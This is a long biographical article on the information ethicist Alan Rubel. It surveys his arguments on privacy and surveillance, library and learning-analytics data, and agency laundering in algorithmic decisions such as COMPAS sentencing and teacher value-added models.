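# Alan Rubel: Career and Work in Information Ethics

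## Training in law and philosophy, and the first work on privacy

Alan Rubel trained as a philosopher and lawyer. He is a professor in the Information School at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and became the school's director in 2021. He writes about privacy, surveillance and the ethics of letting software make decisions about people. His book with Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), is about the last of these topics.

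Rubel works in information ethics, the study of what is right and wrong in collecting, sharing, restricting and using information. Its questions include whether a library should keep old borrowing records and whether the law should let police read them. Informational privacy is the extent to which particular others cannot learn or infer particular things about a person. A patient's diagnosis can be private from her employer even though her doctor knows it. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own values and live by them. Philosophers had often linked the two by arguing that people need privacy to think and choose for themselves. In his early work, Rubel argues that people also need to be able to tell how much privacy they have.

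### Wisconsin, 2003–2010

Rubel earned a J.D. in 2003 and a Ph.D. in philosophy in 2006, both at Wisconsin, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's page *Alan Rubel*. Before finishing his Ph.D., he published two papers with the philosopher Robert Streiffer, in 2004 and 2005, defending labels on genetically engineered food. In April 2004, participants in a privacy colloquium at the University of Utah commented on his work on the USA PATRIOT Act. His article on claims to privacy appeared in the *San Diego Law Review* in 2007, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists his 2009 review of a book about disease surveillance. He joined the Wisconsin faculty in 2010, according to the university's notice *New director for the iSchool*.

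Rubel acknowledges that the central argument of his PATRIOT Act paper closely follows the food papers, though they look out of place in this list. A shopper who cares about genetic engineering cannot act on that concern if she cannot know what she is buying. The idea that people need information to live by their own values also appears in his work on elections and secret searches.

### What presidential candidates owe voters

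Streiffer, Rubel and Julie Fagan argue in *Medical Privacy and the Public's Right to Vote* (2006) that candidates for the US presidency must sometimes give up the confidentiality that protects everyone else's medical records. They start from the principle that leaders may govern only with the consent of the governed, which a community gives by voting. Consent means little when the people giving it lack facts that bear on the decision, which is why a surgeon has to tell a patient the risks of an operation. They conclude that voters have a right to the information they need, including some medical information.

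One historical case is Woodrow Wilson, who hid at least three minor strokes during his first campaign. After his massive stroke in 1919, his wife performed the duties of the office. Another is Paul Tsongas, who ran for the Democratic nomination in 1992 while he and his doctors reported that he had been free of cancer since a transplant in 1986. In fact the lymphoma had come back, and he had received treatment for it in 1987. He died before the end of what would have been his first term.

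Other considerations can still outweigh a right to information, and the authors want to spare candidates a general inspection. Their rule requires a candidate to disclose any condition likely to seriously undermine the ability to perform the "core functions" of the office, meaning those that belong to the job on any reasonable view of it. A president must be alive, conscious and mentally competent, but need not be temperate, because reasonable people disagree about whether the job demands it. Candidates would therefore have to disclose uncontrolled epilepsy or a life expectancy of five years or less, which is roughly a campaign plus a term. They would not have to disclose early prostate cancer, sexual preference, past drug use, or a medical record that would reveal a rape.

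Streiffer and colleagues argue that this duty is compatible with the right to medical privacy. The right is a claim against others, such as doctors and hospitals, who may not release a patient's records without consent. A candidate can hold that claim in full and still have a moral duty to consent. In the scheme they sketch, each candidate would have a standard physical examination, and a bipartisan panel of physicians would review the results and the candidate's medical record and write a report, which the candidate could refuse to release. They accept that people have an interest in keeping illness to themselves, whatever their formal rights, but argue that such interests often give way, as when airline pilots submit to medical examinations every six months.

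The rule is hard to apply. The authors excuse Dick Cheney from disclosing his heart disease partly because he was seeking only the vice presidency. Yet they say Thomas Eagleton, who was also running for vice president, would almost certainly have had to disclose his three hospital stays for depression. Their other reason for excusing Cheney, that his disease was unlikely to kill him within five years, fits the rule better.

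### The secretly subpoenaed library record

Congress passed the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001. Rubel's *Privacy and the USA Patriot Act* (2006), published in *Law and Philosophy* in 2007, deals with two of its provisions. Section 213 lets a court delay telling people that the police have searched their home. Section 215 lets the FBI obtain business records, including library borrowing records, with an order from the special court that handles foreign intelligence cases. The FBI does not have to show that the person whose records it seeks is a suspect, and whoever hands over the records may not tell anyone. Civil liberties groups attacked both provisions as burdens on privacy. Rubel shared their unease but thought the usual theories of privacy could not account for it.

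Suppose the FBI orders a public library to hand over one patron's borrowing record. The librarian complies and, under the gag rule, doesn't tell the patron. The order reduces the patron's privacy, since the government now knows what she reads. Philosophers usually define privacy either by other people's lack of access to information or by a person's control over it. On either definition, the gag leaves her right to privacy unchanged. It gives the FBI no further access, and it takes no control from her, because the library already held the record. If anything, it protects her slightly, since fewer people find out that the FBI is interested in her.

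Rubel then distinguishes having a right from the value of that right to the person who has it. In an election with open polls and an honest count, but no way for voters to learn anything about the candidates, everyone has the right to vote, but that right is worth almost nothing. He measures this value by what the right can do for its holder, given the reasons for having such a right at all. The holder's own opinion of the right does not determine its value. He thinks it is sometimes better to lose part of a right than most of its value. For example, a town does better to let officials appoint a competent dog-catcher than to elect one while knowing nothing about the candidates or the stray dogs.

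A right can become less valuable to someone without anyone wronging them. A person who moves to a remote cabin, for example, gets less out of free speech but has no complaint. Rubel considers a loss less troubling if the right-holder chose it, or if it comes with a larger or fairer share of the right's value for others. He considers it more troubling if it undermines a central reason for having the right, or if the party responsible is the one the right was supposed to restrain. The library patron did not choose the gag, and it makes nobody else's privacy more valuable. The state imposes the gag, and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches is supposed to restrain the state. To determine whether the gag also undermines a central reason for having privacy, Rubel turns to autonomy.

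He argues that to act autonomously, a person must be able to apply her values to her decisions, so she needs the information relevant to those decisions. Whether others are watching is relevant to many of them, because people act differently when they think they have an audience. Respecting her autonomy therefore requires others to provide that information where they can, or at least not to hide it. The gag rule hides it from the patron, who might otherwise have borrowed different books, or the same books in defiance. Even if she would have changed nothing, Rubel thinks the gag fails to respect her, because it leaves her with a false picture of her situation. He takes this point from the philosopher Thomas Hill, who argued that a deception can violate someone's autonomy without changing what she does.

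Rubel concludes from this that privacy about a piece of information has value only to the extent that a person has "warranted confidence" that others will not access it. The account also applies to people in whom the FBI has no interest. A second patron, whose record nobody has requested, has as much privacy as before, but she can no longer treat her librarian's silence as evidence of it, so her right to privacy is also less valuable than it was.

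Many philosophers had held that privacy is valuable for its effects, such as intimacy, creativity and peace of mind. Rubel objects that these benefits come from *believing* that one has privacy. If Congress had passed the Act without anyone noticing, people would have kept that belief and its benefits, so nothing would have been wrong according to a theory based on effects.

Rubel's argument also applies to a wiretap with a judge's warrant, which must be kept secret from its target to be useful. By this reasoning, the wiretap too fails to respect autonomy. Rubel can accept that, because he concludes only that the two provisions need a justification, and that their not expanding anyone's access to information doesn't provide one. He leaves open whether the fight against terrorism does.

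### A definition of his own

The PATRIOT Act paper used other people's definitions of privacy. Five years later, Rubel offered his own in *The Particularized Judgment Account of Privacy* (2011), which treats privacy as a relation between a person P, a domain O such as health or money, and another party Q. P's informational privacy in O consists in limits on Q's "ability to make reasonable particularized judgments" about P.

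A judgment about P is more particularized the more it distinguishes P from other people, or the more detailed it is. P loses no privacy when Q infers that P has a spine from knowing that humans are vertebrates, but does lose privacy when Q knows P's income and investments. A judgment is reasonable when Q's evidence supports it, given a reasonable set of background beliefs, even if the judgment is false.

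Rubel's account of privacy differs from that of the legal scholar Charles Fried, who defined privacy as control over information. When a physician steps out of the examination room so that a patient can discuss treatment with her family, the patient does not control access to the room, because the physician chose to leave and may walk back in at any moment. On Fried's definition, the patient would have no privacy. Rubel thinks she clearly has some, because the physician in the corridor is in no position to judge what the family is saying. The family would also have had privacy, by luck, if the physician had left on an errand of her own. That case answers a possible objection that good manners keep the physician out and so give the patient a sort of control.

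Definitions of privacy based on access have difficulty accounting for false information. If a clinic releases a stranger's medical history under P's name, nobody gains access to a fact about P, yet she has a complaint, even if the false record makes her look healthier than she is. Rubel counts this as a loss of privacy because readers can now reasonably draw conclusions about her health. On his account, how much privacy someone loses also depends on computing power. A customer who gives the same details to a small online shop and to a company with vast databases loses more privacy to the company, which can infer more from them. The privacy she loses at the time of disclosure also covers conclusions that the company will be able to draw only later, with better tools.

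An obvious objection is that, on this view, almost anything affects privacy, even a walk down the street. Rubel accepts this consequence. The walker does lose some privacy about his whereabouts, but the loss is tiny, and most such losses are of no moral concern. He adds that general knowledge can also increase privacy. Alfred Kinsey's research, for example, showed how much people's sex lives vary, which made it harder to guess about the couple next door. Rubel's reply is consistent, but if privacy loss is everywhere, the definition is not enough to determine which losses to resist. That requires an account of why privacy matters, and Rubel doubts that one account can cover both voting records and shopping habits.

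### The NSA's telephone records

In February 2006 a post on the blog Crooked Timber, *Rubel on privacy and the Patriot Act*, pointed readers to the PATRIOT Act paper. That May the foreign intelligence court, which meets in secret, approved the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records under section 215. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting such records since shortly after the 2001 attacks on the president's authority alone. The public found out in June 2013, when newspapers published documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Every day telephone companies gave the agency metadata (the numbers, time and duration) for the calls they handled, but not what the callers said. Analysts had to start each search of the database from a number or other term they had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism.

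In *Privacy, Transparency, and Accountability in the NSA's Bulk Metadata Program*, Rubel (2015) examines three complaints and finds each sound but limited.

- **Legality.** The program was plausibly legal, though only on an aggressive reading of the statute. The court had accepted that everyone's call records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations, because the agency needed all of them to find the few that mattered.
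- **Privacy.** The program reduced people's privacy with respect to the government, but the telephone companies already had the records, and no human being ever saw most of them.
- **Secrecy.** Some surveillance has to be secret. Citizens should still know what *kind* of thing their government does in secret, a condition Rubel takes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Nobody reading section 215 could have guessed at this.

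He argues that the deeper wrong lies in the combination, and he returns to the value of rights to explain why. He imagines two governments, Cheese State and Beer State, whose citizens have the same right to see public records. Cheese State keeps searchable electronic files and Beer State keeps paper, so the right is worth more in Cheese State. In his view, the metadata program made privacy rights worth less in several ways. People could not tell whether the government had their records, or foresee that the law would allow it to have them. They also could not assert a claim against a program they had never heard of.

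Rubel also argues that other rights lost value, because one secret and strained reading of the law gives people reason to expect similar readings of the laws that protect free expression or religious practice. This is the most speculative step in his argument. He cites the government's secret legal memos on torture as well, but two episodes are weak evidence for a prediction about all of constitutional law.

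Rubel (2017), in *Legal Archetypes and Metadata Collection*, makes the bolder claim that "national security rationales cannot by themselves justify some kinds of encroachments on individual privacy". He first builds the best case he can for the other side, which holds that a surveillance program is permissible if it is likely to prevent attacks or help prosecute attackers, is not illegal, and violates no rights. He adds that it must not create threats as serious as those it removes, because a government can turn its powers on its critics. He then concedes, for the sake of argument, that the program works and even that it violates no individual right to privacy, though in 2015 he had argued that it did.

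He still thinks it fails, because "not illegal" is ambiguous. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing about the torture memos, had argued that certain rules are "legal archetypes". Such a rule sums up the spirit of a whole area of law, and lawyers who narrow it through clever interpretation damage that whole area. One of Waldron's examples is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. Rubel proposes another archetype, individualized suspicion, which is the principle that the state may investigate a person only for reasons traceable to that person. He finds it in the Fourth Amendment's requirement of probable cause. He thinks bulk collection violates this principle regardless of what the text of section 215 permits.

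Another part of Waldron's test is whether a violation makes smaller ones look trivial, and Rubel thinks this one did. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended bulk collection under section 215 but still lets the government gather call records up to two links away from a chosen search term. He calls that intrusive and suspects it seems mild mainly by comparison with what came before.

Rubel himself raises the objection that archetypes are a way to read into the law something that is not there. He answers briefly that law does embody values, but he does not show that it embodies this one. Individualized suspicion is also a less secure candidate than the ban on torture, because American law allows many exceptions to the warrant rule. Rubel's own PATRIOT Act paper lists several, including non-criminal administrative searches. A reader could fully accept Waldron's argument about torture and still doubt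 that individualized suspicion has the same standing. The 2015 argument avoids this difficulty because it relies only on people's interest in knowing, at least in outline, what their government may do to them.

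## Libraries, student data and medical research, 2010–2020

Rubel joined the Wisconsin faculty in 2010, in the School of Library and Information Studies, later renamed the Information School. Much of his writing there over the next decade concerns institutions that keep records about people in order to help them, such as libraries, universities and hospitals.

By 2014 he was also an assistant professor in the university's Program in Legal Studies, which later became the Center for Law, Society and Justice. By 2017 he was an associate professor and an affiliate of the law school. He spent 2018–19 as a visiting scholar at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and became director of the Center around 2019, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By 2021 he also belonged to the department of medical history and bioethics. He has served as a senior advisor to the Presidential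 Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which advised President Obama.

### Library books on a Kindle

In 2011 American libraries began lending e-books through Amazon's Kindle service. To borrow one, a patron had to log in to her Amazon account, so Amazon could add the loan and how much of the book she read to its records of her shopping. Some libraries showed patrons a warning before sending them to Amazon's site.

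The American Library Association holds that readers need privacy to have intellectual freedom, the freedom to think, speak and find information as they choose. But intellectual freedom is also a reason to lend the books, since patrons wanted them. In *Libraries, Electronic Resources, and Privacy*, Rubel (2014) argued that librarians could not weigh these considerations until they knew what kind of freedom they meant.

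Political philosophers most often use "freedom" to mean negative freedom, the absence of constraints that other people impose. A book ban takes this freedom away, but Amazon's knowing that someone has borrowed a book does not stop her from reading it. Another tradition equates freedom with self-control. Rubel imagines Ari, who wants to read the novel *Infinite Jest* but cannot tear himself away from the video game *Call of Duty*. Nobody is stopping him, yet he seems unfree. On this view, a reader who avoids certain books because she thinks others are watching is also unfree. However, the view implies that brainwashing Ari into caring only about the game would set him free, and even that surveillance could make people freer, if readers who were ashamed of their taste for potboilers chose better books once everyone could see what they read.

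Rubel's own answer comes from the philosopher John Christman, who treats freedom as a quality of a person's agency. On this view, a person is free only if she acts autonomously, which depends partly on how she came to want what she wants. Suppose a member of a disfavored religious minority suspects that others are reading her library records. She stops borrowing the books she prefers, and after some years she stops wanting them. She now does what she wants, but only because pressure changed what she wanted.

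The account also explains why secret monitoring matters. As Rubel had argued in his PATRIOT Act paper, people are less free when they don't understand their situation. After Congress passed the Act, some libraries proposed signs saying that the FBI had not been there and telling readers to watch for the sign's removal. Rubel thinks such a sign serves readers' freedom by helping them understand their situation, even though it doesn't protect anyone's records and its removal might scare readers away from some books.

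This "positive" intellectual freedom requires libraries to tell patrons what vendors do with their data, and to make the contracts public. It also gives them a reason to offer the Kindle books, since useful options add to a reader's autonomy. Rubel compares a choice among bad options to a choice between flavors of sawdust. Ideally the library would also keep a paper copy for patrons who want the book but not the tracking. He thinks children have a special claim to read unobserved, because they are still forming their tastes.

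Rubel argues that respecting autonomy means giving people a realistic chance to act on their values, whether or not they take it, so disclosure matters even though many people never read privacy policies. A more basic difficulty is that he assumes from the start that intellectual freedom is the justification for readers' privacy, then looks for a conception of freedom that makes this true. Someone who thinks the justification is human dignity could accept all his examples and still reject his conclusion. He admits that the theory does not settle how much privacy to give up for a given gain in access. If nearly all of a library's patrons prefer electronic books, not buying the paper copy might promote autonomy better overall.

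### Forty-two journal contracts

In July 2011 federal prosecutors charged the internet activist Aaron Swartz for downloading thousands of articles from the journal archive JSTOR through MIT's network. The charges relied partly on MIT's license with JSTOR, which prohibited automated downloading. Swartz killed himself in January 2013. The case showed how much could depend on contracts that few readers ever see. Rubel and Mei Zhang, a doctoral student at the school, examined a set of these contracts.

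Rubel and Zhang (2015), in *Four Facets of Privacy and Intellectual Freedom in Licensing Contracts*, drew their sample from 216 licenses that other researchers had obtained from state universities under open-records laws. They took only licenses from 2007 to 2009, choosing four at random from each of ten publishers and adding the two they had from an eleventh. They wrote a codebook of 38 items, mostly yes-or-no, such as whether the library must monitor its users. Each coded 25 licenses, and they agreed 96 percent of the time on the eight they both coded.

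| Term in the license | Licenses, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Library must tell the publisher about unauthorized use | 34 |
| Publisher collects data beyond users' internet addresses | 28 |
| Library must take disciplinary action over unauthorized use | 18 |
| Library must monitor for unauthorized use | 16 |
| Publisher may not give certain data to third parties | 13 |
| Publisher may give data to third parties | 9 |
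| Mentions deleting the data | 1 |

The two model licenses that Rubel and Zhang examined, both drafted by librarians, imposed no duty to monitor, notify or discipline. Five of the actual licenses, including all four from the publisher Emerald, required libraries to share information about users and their activities with the publisher.

Rubel and Zhang found little threat to negative freedom, since publishers have no evident reason to punish anyone for a research topic. They thought the claim that monitoring scares readers off was speculative, because most readers probably don't know about it. Telling readers about the monitoring may inhibit them, but on the 2014 account, keeping them ignorant fails to respect their autonomy because it deprives them of information they have reason to want.

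Rubel and Zhang also considered republican freedom, which is freedom from other people's arbitrary power, even power that nobody uses. For example, a person who prospers because the local mob happens to like her lacks this freedom. Scholars can breach a license just by sending an article to a co-author at another university, and Rubel and Zhang argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was broad enough to make some such breaches crimes. This part of their argument is weaker since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the Act merely by obtaining information for an improper purpose when they are entitled to obtain it.

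The licenses come only from public institutions, and they show what publishers and libraries agreed to, which may differ from what they did. The sample includes four licenses from nearly every publisher, whatever its size, so the percentages cannot show how common a term was across the market. The age of the licenses is less of a problem. Rubel and Zhang checked with the libraries and found that most of the licenses they could trace were still in force through 2013. Seven newer licenses had similar privacy terms.

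Six years later, *Comparing use terms in a Spanish and US research university e-journal licenses* (Fernández-Molina, Eschenfelder and Rubel, 2021) found that licenses had moved closer to the librarians' models in some respects but still fell short on data privacy and libraries' disciplinary duties. The Licensing Privacy Project's *Licensing Privacy Vendor Rubric White Paper* (2022) describes a separate effort to write model contract language that libraries could use to hold vendors accountable.

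### Kyle Jones and learning analytics

Another doctoral student at the school, Kyle Jones, studied learning analytics, in which universities collect and analyze data about students to predict and influence how they learn. For his dissertation, *All the data we can get* (2015), Jones interviewed people at two public universities that were building learning analytics systems. Powerful figures there wanted as much student data as possible. Interviewees said they valued being open with students, but neither university had a systematic way of doing so. Rubel sat on the dissertation committee. Jones later used Rubel's library theory in *Learning Analytics, the Academic Library, and Positive Intellectual Freedom* to show how libraries might take part in learning analytics, which many librarians opposed as surveillance.

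In their first joint paper on the subject, *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics* (2016), Rubel and Jones describe how much universities could already record. Besides keeping grades and financial-aid files, universities logged when students signed in, what they clicked on, what they borrowed from the library and what they read in electronic textbooks. Rubel and Jones expected universities to collect more. For example, radio chips in student ID cards could show which buildings students entered, and food purchases could reveal something about their health. Companies can often use data without names, but a university that wants to help a particular student has to know whose data it is looking at.

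Rubel and Jones propose that a university should not collect information about behavior that it has no legitimate reason to influence. If it may not advise a student to cut back on political activism to protect her grades, it should not track her activism. Advocates of learning analytics often assumed that a university may collect whatever is relevant to learning. Rubel and Jones object that nobody can know in advance what will turn out to be relevant, so this test rules nothing out. Attendance at religious services, for example, might predict grades. Their proposal is the most practical idea in the paper, but it covers only behavior, so it does not settle whether a university may use facts about a student's finances, as the University of Phoenix did to predict who would fail.

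Rubel and Jones also think students should know what a university collects about them and have a reasonable way to opt out beyond choosing a different university or not attending one. They think instructors, advisors and administrators should each need their own justification for seeing a given piece of data. FERPA, the federal student-records law, is less strict and lets staff with a "legitimate educational interest" use a student's records without her consent.

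### A student flagged as at risk

An imaginary case combines several of their examples. An engineering student is taking introductory statistics with 99 others. The instructor grades on a strict curve, and the bottom 25 students cannot continue in the program. Halfway through the course, software that tracks when students watch the online lectures predicts that she will finish in the bottom 25.

An instructor who can see that a student leaves the lectures until the night before each test might grade her more harshly for it, although her grade should depend only on her work. Seeing a prediction of her own performance might also affect the student. At Purdue University, a system called Course Signals showed students their predictions as a red, yellow or green light, and a red light might convince a student that she is no good at the subject.

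Now suppose that neither happens, and that extra tutoring lifts her to 70th place. Another student then drops into the bottom 25. The class as a whole may have learned more statistics, and the flagged student is certainly better off. But the program still loses 25 students, including one who would have stayed if the software had not flagged someone else for help.

Rubel and Jones give other reasons why better grades would not by themselves justify a loss of student privacy. A university might achieve more by spending the money on extra teachers. It might also improve its results by recruiting different students or steering current ones into easier courses, which would not clearly serve students' interests. And privacy may be a right, in which case a modest gain is not enough to override it.

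Rubel and Jones's broadest point is that good grades matter only as evidence of something else, since otherwise a university could just award higher ones. They take their account of the aims of college from Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard. Those aims include critical thinking and citizenship, which both involve thinking for oneself. If students become more cautious when they know they are being observed, learning analytics could raise grades while undermining the education that grades are supposed to measure. Rubel and Jones acknowledge that this depends partly on how much monitoring changes behavior, which is an empirical question.

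In *Data Analytics in Higher Education* (2017), Rubel and Jones compare two university programs. Georgia State University searched years of student records for warning signs, such as a poor grade in a course required for the student's major. When one appeared, the student met with an advisor, and the university hired 42 more advisors to make this possible. Graduation rates rose. At Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland, the president planned to use a personality survey to identify new students likely to drop out, and to get rid of them before they counted in the retention statistics. He resigned soon after the plan became public.

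Both universities wanted better numbers, but only Georgia State pursued them by helping the students it had flagged. Rubel and Jones still worry about one of its warning signs, enrolling in a course unrelated to one's major, because curious students do this too. Georgia State's results are also hard to interpret because it changed its software and staffing at the same time.

### Universities as information fiduciaries

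In *A matter of trust*, Jones, Rubel and their Wisconsin colleague Ellen LeClere next argued that universities owe students loyalty in how they use student data. They describe universities as information fiduciaries, institutions that hold people's data and owe those people duties of loyalty and care, as doctors and lawyers do. They presented versions of the argument at conferences in 2018.

The concept of an information fiduciary comes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wanted to show that the government can restrict what companies do with personal data without violating the companies' freedom of speech. The law already forbids lawyers to reveal their clients' secrets, and Balkin thought similar duties could bind organizations that invite trust. Under his test, an organization is an information fiduciary if it presents itself as respecting privacy, it gives people reason to believe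 it will not misuse their data, and those people reasonably believe this.

Jones and colleagues think universities clearly pass this test. They conclude that a university may use student data only if it has a sound plan that puts students' interests first and fits the purposes of higher education, and the staff to act on what it learns. Other writers had argued that a university with data suggesting a student will fail must act, and that this obligation grows as the data accumulate. Jones and colleagues instead think loyalty to students requires collecting less data.

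One of their examples is a 2018 experiment in which the education company Pearson varied the messages in its programming software for more than 9,000 students at 165 institutions, to see whether some messages led students to attempt and complete more problems. The students did not know about the experiment and had not agreed to it. Jones and colleagues think that FERPA allowed the experiment but that universities betrayed their students' trust by making it possible.

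Academic advising is another example. A student may tell an advisor about personal difficulties and expect advice that suits her. If the university wants better retention figures, the advisor may feel pressure to recommend whatever courses the software predicts she will pass. Higher retention also brings the university more tuition. At Southern Illinois University, the share of new full-time students who stayed from one term to the next rose from 83.1 to 86.7 percent in a year, which was worth nearly a million dollars.

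Balkin's test depends on what students can reasonably believe, so it fits universities less neatly than Jones and colleagues suggest. They cite studies in which students were surprised and uneasy to learn about learning analytics. But a university that openly announced extensive monitoring would give students less reason to expect privacy, and so might owe them less under the test. Jones and colleagues could avoid this result by relying more on Balkin's point that people are vulnerable to institutions they depend on. A student who needs a degree is vulnerable in this way whether or not she trusts her university.

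The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have raised a different objection to Balkin's general idea. A company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by exploiting users' data, its directors cannot also put the users first.

This objection applies directly to for-profit colleges, which have owners, but is much weaker against public and nonprofit universities, which have no shareholders and exist largely to educate students. A 2020 article that PhilPeople lists among Rubel's publications similarly argues that universities should not have the same latitude as profit-seeking companies to collect data. Public and nonprofit universities still care about tuition and rankings, but a competing interest does not cancel a duty of loyalty, just as a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation must still advise a patient against one she does not need.

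Loyalty is harder to apply when students' interests conflict with one another. In the statistics course, helping the flagged student means a classmate loses a place in the program. Trust law handles a similar problem by requiring trustees to be impartial among their beneficiaries. Jones and colleagues do not offer a comparable rule for universities, and they leave to later work what the duty would mean for particular staff and kinds of data.

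### Medical records and brain data

Rubel also worked with others on privacy in medical research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison lists a 2015 article on privacy in pragmatic clinical trials that he wrote with Deven McGraw, Sarah Greene, Caroline Miner, Karen Staman and Mary Jane Welch. Pragmatic trials test treatments during ordinary medical care, and researchers often use records that doctors made to treat their patients. As in learning analytics, researchers then use information that people provided for another purpose. A 2018 chapter with Eran Klein concerns brain–computer interfaces, which let people control devices such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs with brain signals. People cannot use these devices without producing brain data. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, such data are vital to this research, but collecting and using them raises concerns.

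## Algorithms and responsibility: the work with Clinton Castro and Adam Pham

In his papers on libraries and universities, Rubel mostly asked what institutions may learn about people. From 2018 he also wrote with the philosophers Clinton Castro and Adam Pham about automated decision systems, software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people. Castro took his Ph.D. at Wisconsin in 2018 and was an assistant professor at Florida International University when their book appeared. Pham was still at Wisconsin in 2019 and had moved to the California Institute of Technology by 2021.

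The project began with a short paper for a 2018 workshop on bias in algorithms. According to PhilPeople, it outlined six ways in which algorithmic decisions can conflict with agency, autonomy and respect for persons. Agency is the capacity to deliberate, decide and act, and so to answer for what one does. A conference paper and a journal article followed in 2019, both about people who use technology to avoid answering for what they do. "Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons" and "Epistemic Paternalism Online" appeared in 2020. The first drew on cases from criminal sentencing and schools. The second was about changing what people see on the internet to make them better informed.

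Rubel, Castro and Pham brought these arguments together in *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021). One chapter largely reproduces the 2019 article, and others develop the 2020 papers or take up new topics such as democratic legitimacy. With support from a donor to the Information School, they made the book free to read online.

### Agency laundering

*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), by Rubel, Castro and Pham, is about the people who use algorithms to make decisions, whereas most earlier writing on the ethics of algorithms was about the people subject to those decisions. Agency laundering means obscuring one's moral responsibility for an outcome by handing part of the decision to a technology or process.

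Rubel, Castro and Pham hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she had a duty that covered it, her action is a key part of the explanation for it, and she was able to understand what she was doing. Other people may then demand her reasons. Someone who launders her agency arranges things so that people demand reasons from somebody else, or from nobody.

Their first example, which involves no computers, is set at the imaginary Cheese State University, where a department chair wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do it but wants to avoid the phlogiston scholars' anger, so she refers the matter to a committee of people she knows agree with her. When complaints come, she replies that it was the committee's decision. Even if she is right about phlogiston, her colleagues cannot ask for her real reasons, because they think she only set up a committee.

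According to Rubel and colleagues, an agent launders her agency when all of these conditions hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some domain, such as a curriculum.
2. She ensures that another person, process or entity is part of the cause of what happens in that domain.
3. She ascribes morally relevant qualities to it, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication.
4. She thereby obscures how far she herself is a cause.
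5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for events for which she is responsible.

The fifth condition keeps ordinary delegation from counting as laundering. Suppose another chair also knows that any committee would abolish the subject, but appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. She may meet the first four conditions, but she only has to explain why she appointed the committee, and she can do that honestly.

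The distinction can be fine, as with the messages Uber's app sends drivers to keep them working. Some remind a driver that she is close to her own earnings goal for the shift. Others forecast "surge" pricing, the higher fares Uber charges when riders outnumber drivers. Both kinds of message meet the first three conditions, because Uber is responsible for how it recruits drivers, its software helps cause them to drive, and it presents the software's messages as reliable. Rubel, Castro and Pham think the goal reminders fail the last two conditions, because Uber is plainly trying to keep the driver on the road and has said so.

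The surge forecasts are different because they can help make themselves false. Many drivers who read that New Year's Eve will be busy may head for Times Square. If enough of them come, supply meets demand and the surge disappears. Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick said the market set the price, not Uber. But Uber designed the pay system, sent the message and benefited from the extra drivers. By pointing to the market, it avoids explaining why it invited drivers to seek a premium that their arrival could remove.

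The conclusion about the goal reminders is less certain. The evidence that Uber has been open about them is a spokesperson's statement to the *New York Times*, which a driver may never have read. Rubel, Castro and Pham also acknowledge that if the app affected drivers almost like an addiction, Uber's role would be larger than it appears, and the reminders might be laundering too.

Agency laundering differs from what the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap". Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its behavior may become so unpredictable that nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. One of his examples is a toy robot that injures a child while learning its way around a new home. Rubel and colleagues reply that Matthias looks only at the moment of the injury. By then, the manufacturer had already decided to design and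 sell a toy heavy and mobile enough to knock a child over, perhaps without testing it fully. Saying that nobody could have foreseen what the software would do draws attention away from those decisions, so claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency.

Rubel, Castro and Pham leave open whether any real responsibility gaps exist. Their reply is strongest when the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer that tested the toy thoroughly and published the results could truthfully say that it had not foreseen the accident, and in saying so it would not be concealing anything it did.

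### A defendant, some teachers and a tenant

The book opens with three court cases, which Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Introduction*, use as reference points for the chapters that follow.

In February 2013 Michael Vang fired a shotgun twice from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He and Eric Loomis soon crashed the car and fled on foot. Loomis said he had joined Vang only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and under the plea agreement the judge could treat the facts behind three dismissed charges as true. The judge ordered a report that included scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. COMPAS uses information such as a defendant's arrests, housing, work and friends to estimate the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not suitable for deciding how severe a sentence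 should be, but the prosecution urged the judge to use them, and the judge mentioned them at sentencing. Loomis received consecutive terms totaling sixteen and a half years.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It ruled that courts may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that reports containing them must carry warnings. The 2019 article cites this ruling as an example of how to avoid agency laundering, since it keeps responsibility with the judge. In the book's acknowledgments, Rubel discloses that Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, who wrote the opinion, was a mentor of his, and says this did not affect the analysis. The ruling may do less than Rubel, Castro and Pham suggest, because a judge swayed by a high score can still list other reasons afterwards, perhaps sincerely. They reply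 that this would hide the influence of COMPAS, not of the court, but either way the defendant would lack a true account of his sentence.

The other two opening cases concern "value-added models", which estimate how much each teacher contributes to students' test scores. Tennessee required schools to evaluate all teachers with such a model, although about half of them taught subjects that the state's tests did not cover. Those teachers received their school's average score. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art, and observers rated both excellent. When their schools' averages fell from the best possible score to the worst in 2013–14, Wagner lost her bonus and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure. A court upheld the system.

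Houston's school district used a similar model to decide which teachers to dismiss. Because each score depended on all the others, the district refused to correct individual mistakes, saying that a correction would mean paying for the whole analysis again and might change every other teacher's score. Here the court accepted the teachers' complaint that they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The 2019 article treats Houston as a clear case of laundering. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of students' progress, which is different from a teacher's contribution to that progress. It therefore gave the teachers it dismissed a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs.

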